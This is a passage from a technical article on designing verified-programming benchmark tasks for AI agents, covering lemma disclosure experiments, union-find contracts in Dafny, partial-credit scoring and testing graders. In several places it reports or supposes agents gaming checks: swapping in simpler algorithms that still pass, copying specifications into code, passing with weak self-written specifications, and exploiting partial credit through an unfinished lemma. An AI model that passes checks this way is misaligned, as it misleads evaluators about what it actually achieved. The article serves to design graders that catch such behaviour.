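| Overall | 460 | 57% / 87% | 10.9 / 30.8 | $10.8 / $52.0 |

Nearly all of Opus's net loss comes from the Anvil controller. Opus proved at least 47 of that project's 58 lemma-based tasks when it had the lemma statements, and 24 when it didn't. On the other 402 tasks, its success rate was about 93% either way. The human proofs for the controller use long chains of lemmas and often strengthen an invariant until it is inductive, as in the merge loop but on a much larger scale.

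The lemmas also saved Opus money on tasks that it could prove without them. Yang and colleagues estimate that removing them made Opus about twice as slow and four times as expensive. The comparison is not quite fair, because the averages with lemmas (15.3 minutes and $13.65) cover all 849 tasks, including 389 whose human proofs used no lemmas, and Sonnet proved about 93% of those. But even if those 389 had cost nothing, the rest would have averaged only $25 with the lemmas, so removing them at least doubled Opus's cost. For Sonnet, the same calculation gives a minimum increase of only about 4%. On the Anvil controller, Sonnet spent slightly less without the lemmas, perhaps because it gave up sooner.

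These results suggest that as models improve, lemma statements will make less difference to whether an agent succeeds. A strong agent can find a workable way to divide most proofs into lemmas, and providing the human division mainly reduces the searching needed. The newer GPT-6 Sol likewise finished most of the proofs from which Silva and colleagues had removed every lemma. On the hardest proofs, however, the statements can still determine whether an agent succeeds. The comparison also covers only two models, both from 2025, with one run per task.

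Small programs are closer to a typical algorithm task than operating systems are. On HumanEval-Verus, a collection of short verified programs, Sonnet succeeded 92% of the time on 74 tasks and 74% of the time on 27 no-lemma tasks. The no-lemma tasks come from programs whose proofs need lemmas, so they are probably harder than average, and the gap overstates the effect of removing the statements.

A task author who leaves half a proof in the file as an example may give away more of the solution than any required lemma would. Atmosphere had 17 proofs that people had mostly written but not finished. Sonnet completed 16 of them when it could see the human work and only six when it started from scratch.

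### Knowing which lemmas to use

Even when all the relevant lemmas are available, an agent has to recognise which ones matter. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects. In the curated condition, the model saw the definitions and lemma statements that the original proof used from other files. In the full condition, it saw the same material along with the rest of the project, or as much of the rest as would fit. Neither condition included the lemmas' proofs.

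Gemini 3 Pro proved 41.0% of the theorems with the curated selection and 34.8% with the full project. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 31.2% and 23.2%. Being told which lemmas are useful therefore raised the success rate by six to eight percentage points, although some of the gain may come from having less text to read. The full project can also help in ways the selection can't. For example, one theorem about converting a value to 32 bits has a 64-bit counterpart elsewhere in the project. The original proof doesn't cite that counterpart, but a model could imitate it.

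Removing lemma statements had a larger effect. On a separate set of 100 tasks, Gemini proved 65% when it could see the earlier lemmas in the same file, and 41% when it couldn't. These lemmas are often the immediate steps towards the theorem, so they are the closest match to a required decomposition.

In an older experiment, Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, removed context from two Rocq projects. One, hs-to-coq, has 187 theorems about translated Haskell functions. The other, Verdi, has 579 about distributed systems. Each model had a single attempt per theorem and no feedback from the prover. These are the success rates for OpenAI's o4-mini:

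| Context | hs-to-coq | Verdi |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier part of the file, and statements from other files | 51.9% | 29.7% |
| Only the earlier part of the file | 43.3% | 30.6% |
| Only the statements used by the original proof | 43.3% | 21.4% |
| Neither | 27.8% | 7.8% |

The large drop in the last row can't be attributed to lemmas alone, because the model also lost the definitions of the functions it was reasoning about. The third row is more informative. The model still had every project statement that the original proof used, but it could no longer see the rest of the file, which contains finished proofs and other lemmas. This lowered its result on Verdi by eight percentage points.

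A neighbouring lemma can give away much of a proof. One theorem in Verdi states that a node that hasn't been initialised can't have failed, and its original proof takes 29 tactics. Just above it in the file is a proved theorem that every failed node has been initialised. The two are logically equivalent, and o4-mini derived the first from the second in four tactics. The original proof didn't use the earlier theorem, so a list of the lemmas cited in that proof would not have revealed the shortcut.

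Bayazıt and colleagues also found that some of the longer generated proofs in Verdi were identical to the originals, which are public. If a model has memorised a proof, hiding the lemma statements withholds little from it.

### Partial solutions and hints that don't help

Giving an agent part of the solution doesn't always raise its success rate. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) turns problems from the VerifyThis competitions into 154 tasks in which a model writes the specification, program and proof from an English description. A second collection, VerifyThisBenchXS, is meant to be easier and has 481 tasks that supply part of a human solution. On the first attempt, OpenAI's o3-mini passed 3.62% of the original tasks and 1.04% of the VerifyThisBenchXS tasks.

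Most of this difference comes from the choice of verifiers. The original benchmark uses seven, and the easier one uses five, leaving out the two on which o3-mini did best. On the five shared verifiers, o3-mini passed 1.30% of the original tasks and 1.04% of the easier ones at the first attempt, and 3.77% and 6.44% after four rounds of error messages. Several other models also did better with the partial solutions after feedback. DeepSeek's overall rate, for example, rose from 5.19% to 16.01%.

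The two sets also differ in what counts as success. In the original tasks, the model writes its own specification, so it can pass with a weak one. When Deng and colleagues asked the models whether their verified solutions matched the problem, the models accepted fewer than half. In many of the easier tasks, the model must satisfy a specification someone else wrote.

Supplying a program can also make a task harder. Across all nine models, the success rate after feedback was 9.34% when the task supplied only a specification, and 6.30% when it also supplied the program and the model had to add the missing loop invariants. This is weak evidence because the two groups contain different tasks, but it is consistent with the results from Vero, where agents sometimes proved more about their own code than about the reference code.

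Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) found that hints in English had mixed effects on *MathAdv*, a benchmark of 298 university mathematics problems in Lean. Many of the problems come with a multiple-choice question about which theorem or idea is most useful. For a problem about the expected duration of a random walk, the options include the optional stopping theorem and four other results. Yuan and colleagues turned the correct answers into hints and added them to the proof tasks. The hints helped two general-purpose DeepSeek models but substantially reduced the success of two versions of Goedel-Prover, a model specialised in Lean proofs.

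The specialised models may not have understood the hints. They answered only about 20% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, roughly the rate expected from guessing among five options. Extra English text also makes the prompt less like the formal problems they were trained on. A required lemma is written in Lean, so these models might handle it better, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Specifications that contain the program

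A required statement can also reveal the code. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, wrote Lean specifications for 161 small programming problems and tried to keep the implementation out of them. One of their examples is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. A simplified version of the specification they wanted to avoid describes the program `f` directly:

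```lean
f 0 = 0 ∧ f 1 = 1 ∧ ∀ n, f (n + 2) = f n + f (n + 1)
```

An agent can copy these three equations into a recursive function, and the proof is then almost immediate. Thakur and colleagues instead define a relation between a position and its Fibonacci number:

```lean
inductive Fib : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | zero : Fib 0 0
  | one : Fib 1 1
  | step : ∀ n a b, Fib n a → Fib (n + 1) b → Fib (n + 2) (a + b)
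```

The specification then requires `Fib n (f n)` for every `n`. Lean can't run `Fib` as a program, so the agent has to write its own function and prove that it satisfies the relation. Using a relation makes the proof less trivial but does little to hide the algorithm, since the relation still contains the recurrence and anyone who reads it can see how to compute the sequence.

In another example, a function should return true if a list is a palindrome and its sum is within a limit. When the specification stated this as a single condition, GPT-4o copied the condition into the program and proved it by unfolding the definitions. When Thakur and colleagues split the condition into several implications, GPT-4o wrote a reasonable program but its proof failed. The rewritten specification revealed less of the solution but was also harder to prove, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in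 results came from revealing less.

Some specifications unavoidably give away the solution. MD5, a standard way to compute a short fingerprint of a file, has no simple description apart from its steps, so any exact specification has to spell them out. Thakur and colleagues left the MD5 problem out.

Revealing the code matters less when the task names its algorithm. The recursion equation `sort_split` practically contains the body of merge sort, but an agent asked for merge sort already knows to sort two halves and merge them. The task author has more reason to avoid giving away the proof, particularly the invariants.

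### Measuring disclosure for one task

A task author can estimate how much the statements give away by running the same agent, with the same budget, on three versions of the task:

| Version | Lemma statements in the file | What the agent must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | No | The main theorem |
| Optional | Yes | The main theorem, and any lemma it uses |
| Required | Yes | The main theorem and every lemma |

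Suppose the agent succeeds in 40% of runs on the hidden version, 70% on the optional version and 55% on the required version. Seeing the statements then raises the success rate by 30 percentage points, and having to prove all of them lowers it by 15. Comparing only the hidden and required versions would show a gain of 15 points, which is half the benefit of seeing the statements. If the two effects were equal in size, that comparison would show no gain even though the statements helped.

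The author needs many runs to measure this for a single task. When success rates are near 50%, 20 runs of each version give a 95% margin of error of about 31 percentage points on the difference. Reducing the margin to 14 points, the size of Sonnet's drop on VeruSAGE-Bench, takes about 100 runs of each version. A benchmark's overall score can stay nearly constant even when results on individual tasks vary between runs. When Yang and colleagues ran o4-mini three times on the same 100 tasks, it solved 41, 39 and 39 of them, but it solved 56 at least once.

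For a whole benchmark, it is more efficient to run every task with and without the required statements, then count the tasks the agent solves in only one of the two versions. If it solves 30 tasks only with the statements and 10 only without them, the statements probably help. Yang and colleagues used this method, known as McNemar's test, to compare models and agents.

In an algorithm task, hiding the statements may also change which program the agent writes. An agent that doesn't see `merge_sorted` might submit an insertion sort, and it could succeed more often because the problem is easier. The author can prevent this by supplying the same finished program in all three versions, or can count only the submissions that implement the requested algorithm. A lemma about `merge` also reveals that `merge` exists, so that function's stub should stay in every version.

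The agent may also find the hidden statements elsewhere. For example, an agent that can read the source of Lean's library can find suitable lemmas next to the library's merge sort. The three versions would then give similar results, which correctly shows that the task's statements reveal little to that agent. The result wouldn't apply to an unfamiliar algorithm or to an agent without access to the library.

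Success rates become uninformative when the agent nearly always succeeds, as Opus did on most of VeruSAGE-Bench. The author can then compare the cost of a successful run between versions, but only if their success rates are similar. Otherwise the hidden version may seem to cost less because the agent solves only its easiest tasks or gives up early.

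## How can a task author choose and test the requirements?

A task author has to decide which parts of the algorithm to name, how much each contract should require, and how to score a submission that meets only some of the requirements. Before release, the author can test these choices on programs that the grader clearly should accept or reject.

### Which parts to name

A one-sentence description of the algorithm is a good place to start. Merge sort sorts two halves of a list and merges them, so `merge` belongs in the task. A reference proof contains much more. In Lean, it may include lemmas showing that joining the two halves gives back the original list and that each half is shorter than the whole. The proof of the reference program needs these lemmas, but a proof of a bottom-up merge sort doesn't.

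Lemmas that exist mainly to satisfy the verification tool are common in difficult proofs. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes LemmaNet, a system that proves statements generated by the tool Frama-C about C programs. One statement is that a Linux function that reads a string two characters at a time never has a reading position behind the start. This is obvious, because the position only moves forward, but Frama-C turns it into a formula with more than twenty conditions on memory blocks and integer sizes. LemmaNet proved it using two lemmas about addresses that are unrelated to what the function computes. The first states that two addresses can be in order only if they belong to the same memory block, and the second that moving the later address forward keeps them in order.

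LemmaNet proved 364 of 941 such statements, including 78 that none of three other tools could prove. Of those 78 proofs, 69 used helper lemmas, and Zhao, Tu and their co-authors classified these 69 by hand. In 61 of them, at least one lemma connected Frama-C's representation to the meaning of the program. Lemmas were used to narrow the search in 40 proofs, to rewrite terms in 34 and to derive a stronger fact in 33. Many proofs used lemmas for several of these purposes.

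An author who copies every lemma from a reference proof will therefore probably copy some that reflect the tool or the data representation. An agent that uses a different representation would then have to prove lemmas it doesn't need. The figure of 61 is a count of proofs, so it doesn't give the share of such lemmas. That share is probably lower for lists in Lean than for C, where Frama-C has to model memory in detail.

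Extra lemmas can also hinder a proof. LemmaNet failed on 25 statements that the simpler agent it builds on could prove. In 12 cases, the definitions in its lemmas clashed with those already loaded, and in seven it spent too many steps adapting or proving lemmas. In the other six, the added context led it to try a different strategy, which failed.

To decide whether to require a lemma, the author can ask whether another implementation of the same algorithm, with different data structures, would still need it. The author can also write down which step of the main proof uses each lemma. Similarly, in the prover from *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, an agent that proposes a helper lemma must name the goals the lemma will help prove. The launch page for *VeriBench*, a Lean benchmark from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, lists two common faults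 in draft theorems. Some repeat another theorem under a new name, and some hold for any implementation.

### Checking that the lemmas fit together

Software can check some properties of a list of lemmas. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, devised a score for this purpose while training a model to prove Lean programs correct. The program and its main theorem are fixed, and the model proposes lemmas that split the theorem into easier parts. A proposal is valid only if it passes three checks:

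- Lean accepts a proof of the main theorem that takes the lemmas as given.
- That proof uses every lemma.
- A random tester finds no counterexample to any lemma in up to 1,000 trials.

The second check stops the model from padding the list, and the third discards false lemmas, from which almost anything might follow. A valid proposal could still be useless, for example if its only lemma restates the theorem. The score therefore also measures how much simpler the lemmas are. It takes the size *d* of a statement to be the number of logical and program operators in it, and combines the sizes of the lemmas as follows:

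```
D = T · log( exp(d₁/T) + … + exp(dₖ/T) )
r = max( 1 − D / d(G), 0 )
S = r · v
```

Here `G` is the main theorem, and `v` is 1 for a valid proposal and 0 otherwise. `D` is slightly larger than the size of the largest lemma, and the constant `T` controls how much the smaller lemmas add to `D`.

In one example, a function finds the only number that occurs once in a list where every other number occurs twice. The main theorem has size 18. A lemma of size 7 covers the number that occurs once, and a lemma of size 8 covers the rest. With `T` equal to 1, `D` is about 8.3, so the score is 1 − 8.3/18, or about 0.54. If either lemma were as large as the theorem, the score would be 0.

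Depending on the benchmark, the checks rejected 45% to 59% of proposed splits because the main theorem's proof failed. In 32% to 46% of runs, the tester found a counterexample to at least one lemma. The finished system proved 62.0% of 427 programs, including 62.3% of those in AlgoVeri. The best earlier specialised prover proved 23.8% overall, but the two systems had different search budgets.

Li and colleagues also report that an unnormalised version of the score separates theorems their system proved from those it didn't. In a random pair of one proved and one unproved theorem from the Verina benchmark, the proved one has the better score about 90% of the time. But the unnormalised version isn't divided by the size of the theorem, so a small theorem scores well however the model splits it, and small theorems are probably easier to prove. The result doesn't show that the score can pick the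 better of two splits of the same theorem.

A task author can run the same checks on the reference solution to see whether the required lemmas are enough to prove the main theorem, whether any are superfluous, and whether one contains nearly all the difficulty. Random testing takes particularly little effort. Li and colleagues applied it to the main theorems too and refuted 47 of the 427, so it can find faults that benchmark authors have missed. It is less reliable for lemmas whose assumptions random inputs rarely satisfy. A random list of ten different numbers is sorted about once in 3.6 million draws, so a tester that draws lists at random will test `merge_sorted` almost entirely on very short lists.

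A low score doesn't prove that a set of lemmas is bad. Li and colleagues scored human proofs of 14 program-correctness theorems from the CSLib library. Nine scored above 0, including 0.502 for the theorem that merge sort returns a sorted list, but five scored 0. All 18 theorems of other kinds, such as results in pure mathematics, also scored 0.

More importantly for algorithm tasks, the score can't show which algorithm a program uses. It takes the program as given, so a good set of lemmas about insertion sort could score as well as one about merge sort. A high score can even indicate a problem, because lemmas that make the remaining steps easy may also reveal most of the proof.

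### One contract for union-find

How strong a contract should be depends on which programs the author wants to exclude. Take AlgoVeri's union-find task, where some agents left out path compression. Each item points to a parent, and lookups follow these pointers to a root. The frozen part of a Dafny version could be:

```dafny
predicate InRange(p: seq<nat>) {
  forall i :: 0 <= i < |p| ==> p[i] < |p|
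}
function Up(p: seq<nat>, x: nat, k: nat): nat
  requires InRange(p) && x < |p|
  ensures Up(p, x, k) < |p|
  decreases k
{
  if k == 0 then x else Up(p, p[x], k - 1)
}
function Root(p: seq<nat>, x: nat): nat
  requires InRange(p) && x < |p|
{
  Up(p, x, |p|)
}
predicate Forest(p: seq<nat>) {
  InRange(p) && forall x: nat :: x < |p| ==> p[Root(p, x)] == Root(p, x)
}
predicate OnPath(p: seq<nat>, x: nat, z: nat)
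  requires InRange(p) && x < |p|
{
  exists k: nat :: k <= |p| && Up(p, x, k) == z
}
```

`Up` follows `k` pointers from `x`. A root points to itself. In a structure with *n* items and no other loops, *n* steps always reach a root, so `Forest` holds exactly when there are no other loops. `OnPath` means that a lookup of `x` passes through `z`.

The required helper is `Find`, and the author writes `Union` in full. `Union` calls `Find` on two items and makes one root point to the other, so the agent can't verify `Find` and then use a different lookup. A basic contract for `Find` would be:

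```dafny
method Find(a: array<nat>, x: nat) returns (r: nat)
  requires x < a.Length && Forest(a[..])
  modifies a
  ensures Forest(a[..]) && r == Root(old(a[..]), x)
  ensures forall z: nat :: z < a.Length ==>
    Root(a[..], z) == Root(old(a[..]), z)
```

The contract for `Find` requires that it return the right root, create no loops and leave every item's root unchanged. `Union` needs nothing more, but a plain lookup that does no path compression also satisfies this contract. *A Monadic Framework for Relational Verification* (2017) proves that plain and compressing lookups return the same root and that later lookups give the same answers after either one, so no contract about returned roots can distinguish them.

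A time limit on single lookups may not help either. According to *Concurrent Disjoint Set Union* (2020), lookups take logarithmic time with or without compression if unions choose which root to keep by a suitable rule, such as group size. Compression saves time over a long series of lookups.

A subtler substitute redirects only the item the caller asked about. *Efficient verification of imperative programs using auto2* (2016) defines a function `ufa_compress` that does this, and proves that the structure stays valid and no root changes. A program can compress a whole path by calling it on each item. But if a task required only this function and its lemmas, an agent could call it once per lookup and leave the other items on the path as far from the root as before.

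The author could demand full compression by adding this line to the contract:

```dafny
  ensures forall z: nat :: z < a.Length && OnPath(old(a[..]), x, z)
    ==> a[z] == r
```

Requiring path compression excludes substitutes, but it also excludes some good implementations. *A Randomized Concurrent Algorithm for Disjoint Set Union* (2016) describes two other standard ways to shorten a path. Splitting makes every item on the path point to its grandparent, and halving does this for every other item. Both methods need one pass over the path, while compression needs two because the program has to find the root before it can redirect anything.

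In the earlier chain, 5 leads through 4, 3 and 2 to the root, 1. A halving lookup of 5 makes 5 point to 3 and 3 point to 1, so 5 is now two steps from the root instead of four. The line above would reject this result because 5 doesn't point directly to 1.

Guttmann (2023), in *Relation-Algebraic Verification of Disjoint-Set Forests*, verified all three methods in the prover Isabelle. Their postconditions have the same core, which is close to the basic contract here, and each adds one equation giving the exact new parents. An author who wants one particular method can require its equation. To accept all three, the author needs a weaker condition that they have in common:

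```dafny
  ensures forall z: nat, k: nat ::
    z < a.Length && OnPath(old(a[..]), x, z) && Up(old(a[..]), z, k) == r
      ==> Up(a[..], z, k / 2 + 1) == r
  ensures forall z: nat :: z < a.Length && !OnPath(old(a[..]), x, z)
      ==> a[z] == old(a[z])
```

The first condition requires any item on the path that was within `k` steps of the root to be within `k / 2 + 1` steps after the lookup, rounding the division down. In the example, item 5 may then be at most three steps away and item 4 at most two. Halving leaves both two steps away. A plain lookup leaves 5 four steps away, and redirecting only 5 leaves 4 three steps away, so both substitutes fail. The second condition stops `Find` from rewriting pointers that the lookup did not visit.

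The author can leave out the lemma that redirecting an item to its root leaves every other item's root unchanged. It explains why compression is safe, but a halving program redirects items to their grandparents and might never use it. A version about redirecting to any ancestor further up the path would suit all three methods. But even that version wouldn't exclude either substitute, because it doesn't specify what `Find` does, and it would reveal part of the proof.

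### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

The simplest rule gives a submission 1 point if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Each additional requirement makes this rule stricter. If an agent has a 95% chance of proving each of ten lemmas, independently of the others, it proves all ten only about 60% of the time.

Partial credit gives more information about unsuccessful attempts, but it needs a rule for combining different kinds of success. Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBench*, give agents a Python program and ask for a Lean version with theorems and proofs. Their score for the agent's work uses three numbers between 0 and 1:

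- whether the Lean file compiles (0 or 1);
- the share of the theorems and lemmas in the file that contain no `sorry`;
- how closely these statements match those in a reference file, as estimated by a language model.

The score is the geometric mean of the three, the cube root of their product, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, received 1.000, 0.237 and 0.102. An ordinary average would be 0.45, mostly because its files compile, whereas the geometric mean is 0.29.

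This protects against a failure in one of the three numbers, but the second number is an average in which an easy lemma counts as much as the main theorem. In VeriBench, an agent that states only easy theorems loses credit on the third number because its theorems don't match the reference. With a required decomposition, the task author supplies the statements, so the third number would always be 1 and the agent would no longer lose credit for proving only the easy ones.

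Suppose a merge sort task has nine required lemmas and a main theorem. Submission A proves all nine lemmas but not the main theorem. Submission B proves the main theorem with some lemmas of its own, along with five of the required ones. The scores would be:

| Scoring rule | Submission A | Submission B |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Share of statements proved | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| VeriBench's rule | 0.97 | 0.84 |
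| Main theorem as a separate factor | 0 | 0.82 |

Only B contains a verified sorting program, yet A scores higher under two of the rules. The last rule avoids this by multiplying three numbers: whether the file compiles, the share of lemmas proved, and whether the main theorem is proved. A task author could also keep all-or-nothing scoring for the main result and publish the number of lemmas proved alongside that score.

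Whichever rule the author uses, the grader should trace each proof's dependencies before counting it. Otherwise an agent could leave all the difficult reasoning to one unfinished lemma and get credit for everything else.

### Testing the grader before release

A task author should grade the reference solution before any other submission, because it may be incomplete. VeriBench's reference files, for example, contain proofs of only about 57% of their own theorems. Miranda and colleagues report this figure separately so that readers can tell incomplete references from weak agents.

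For some of AlgoVeri's harder tasks, Zhao and colleagues split the specification into clauses and proved in Lean that no clause contradicted itself and that dropping any clause would allow some unintended behaviour. A task author can apply the second check to required statements. If no known substitute passes when a lemma is removed, the lemma may only be adding work. The first check is not enough, because clauses that are each consistent can still conflict with one another. For example, no routine can satisfy the strict partition contract when the list contains another copy of the pivot. A complete reference solution rules out such conflicts.

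The author then needs a collection of known substitutes and a collection of correct variants, each with the best proof that the requirements allow. For `Find`, the definitions determine the following results:

| Program | Basic contract | Full compression required | Shorter path required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compression | accept | accept | accept |
| Path halving | accept | reject | accept |
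| Plain lookup | accept | reject | reject |
| Redirects only the starting item | accept | reject | reject |
| **Substitutes accepted** | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| **Correct versions rejected** | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Both error rates matter, since a grader that rejects everything never accepts a substitute but also rejects every correct solution. Publishing only the number of substitutes caught would make the second and third contracts look equally good.

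The author has to prepare the variants carefully, because a merge sort written without seeing the task will fail just for lacking a function called `merge` with the right type. It's fairer to give the program to a person or agent who may rename and rearrange its parts but may not change the algorithm. If the program still can't meet the requirements, that is a false rejection. If it passes only after they add a function that does no useful work, the author should record that too.

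A small collection of variants gives only a rough estimate of how often the grader wrongly rejects a solution. If it wrongly rejects none of ten variants, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 variants, it could still be about 10%. These limits also assume that the variants resemble what agents will submit. Textbook versions are easy to collect, but agents may write programs that no textbook contains.

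The task author should run agents on the task with and without the required statements. Comparing the runs measures how much the statements reveal, and the runs without them show how often agents replace the algorithm. If those agents nearly always write path compression when the description asks for it, the stronger contract may not be worth requiring. A person should read the accepted programs from the runs with the statements and add any new substitute to the collection.

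### When to fix the program or add a judge

If the author only wants to know whether an agent can prove a particular algorithm correct, supplying the finished program is simpler, as in Vero's proof-only mode. The agent then has no algorithm to replace, and the author doesn't need to require any lemmas. However, this doesn't test whether an agent can design a program it can also verify, and it may make small tasks too easy. The prover in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* works with fixed programs and solves up to 100% of the tasks on two benchmarks, though only 60.5% on Vero.

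The supplied program must use the right algorithm. AlgoVeri has no reference implementations, so the researchers behind that prover had GPT-5.6-Sol write them, then checked by hand that each met its specification. A program can meet its specification without using the named algorithm, so an author who generates programs this way should also compare them with the algorithm's description.

A language-model judge, like the one in AlgoVeri, is more useful when the algorithm has many acceptable forms or when its distinguishing feature is hard to express in a contract. Quicksort is an example because a contract for `Partition` can exclude either selection sort or some ordinary array versions of quicksort, depending on how strong the contract is. The task author can ask the judge to compare the whole program with a written description that lists the acceptable variants.

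Judges make mistakes too. Miranda and colleagues compared a model's ratings of theorem statements with those of five people and found a correlation of 0.61, or about 0.38 when they compared only the rankings. A judge of algorithms could do better or worse. The task author can test the judge on the same substitutes and variants as the formal grader and report the same two error rates.

For union-find, a judge would be a useful addition to the stronger contract, which describes only the final pointers. An agent could satisfy that contract with a `Find` that searches for the root again at every item on the path, or one that scans the whole array before changing a few pointers. A reader would notice the wasted work immediately.
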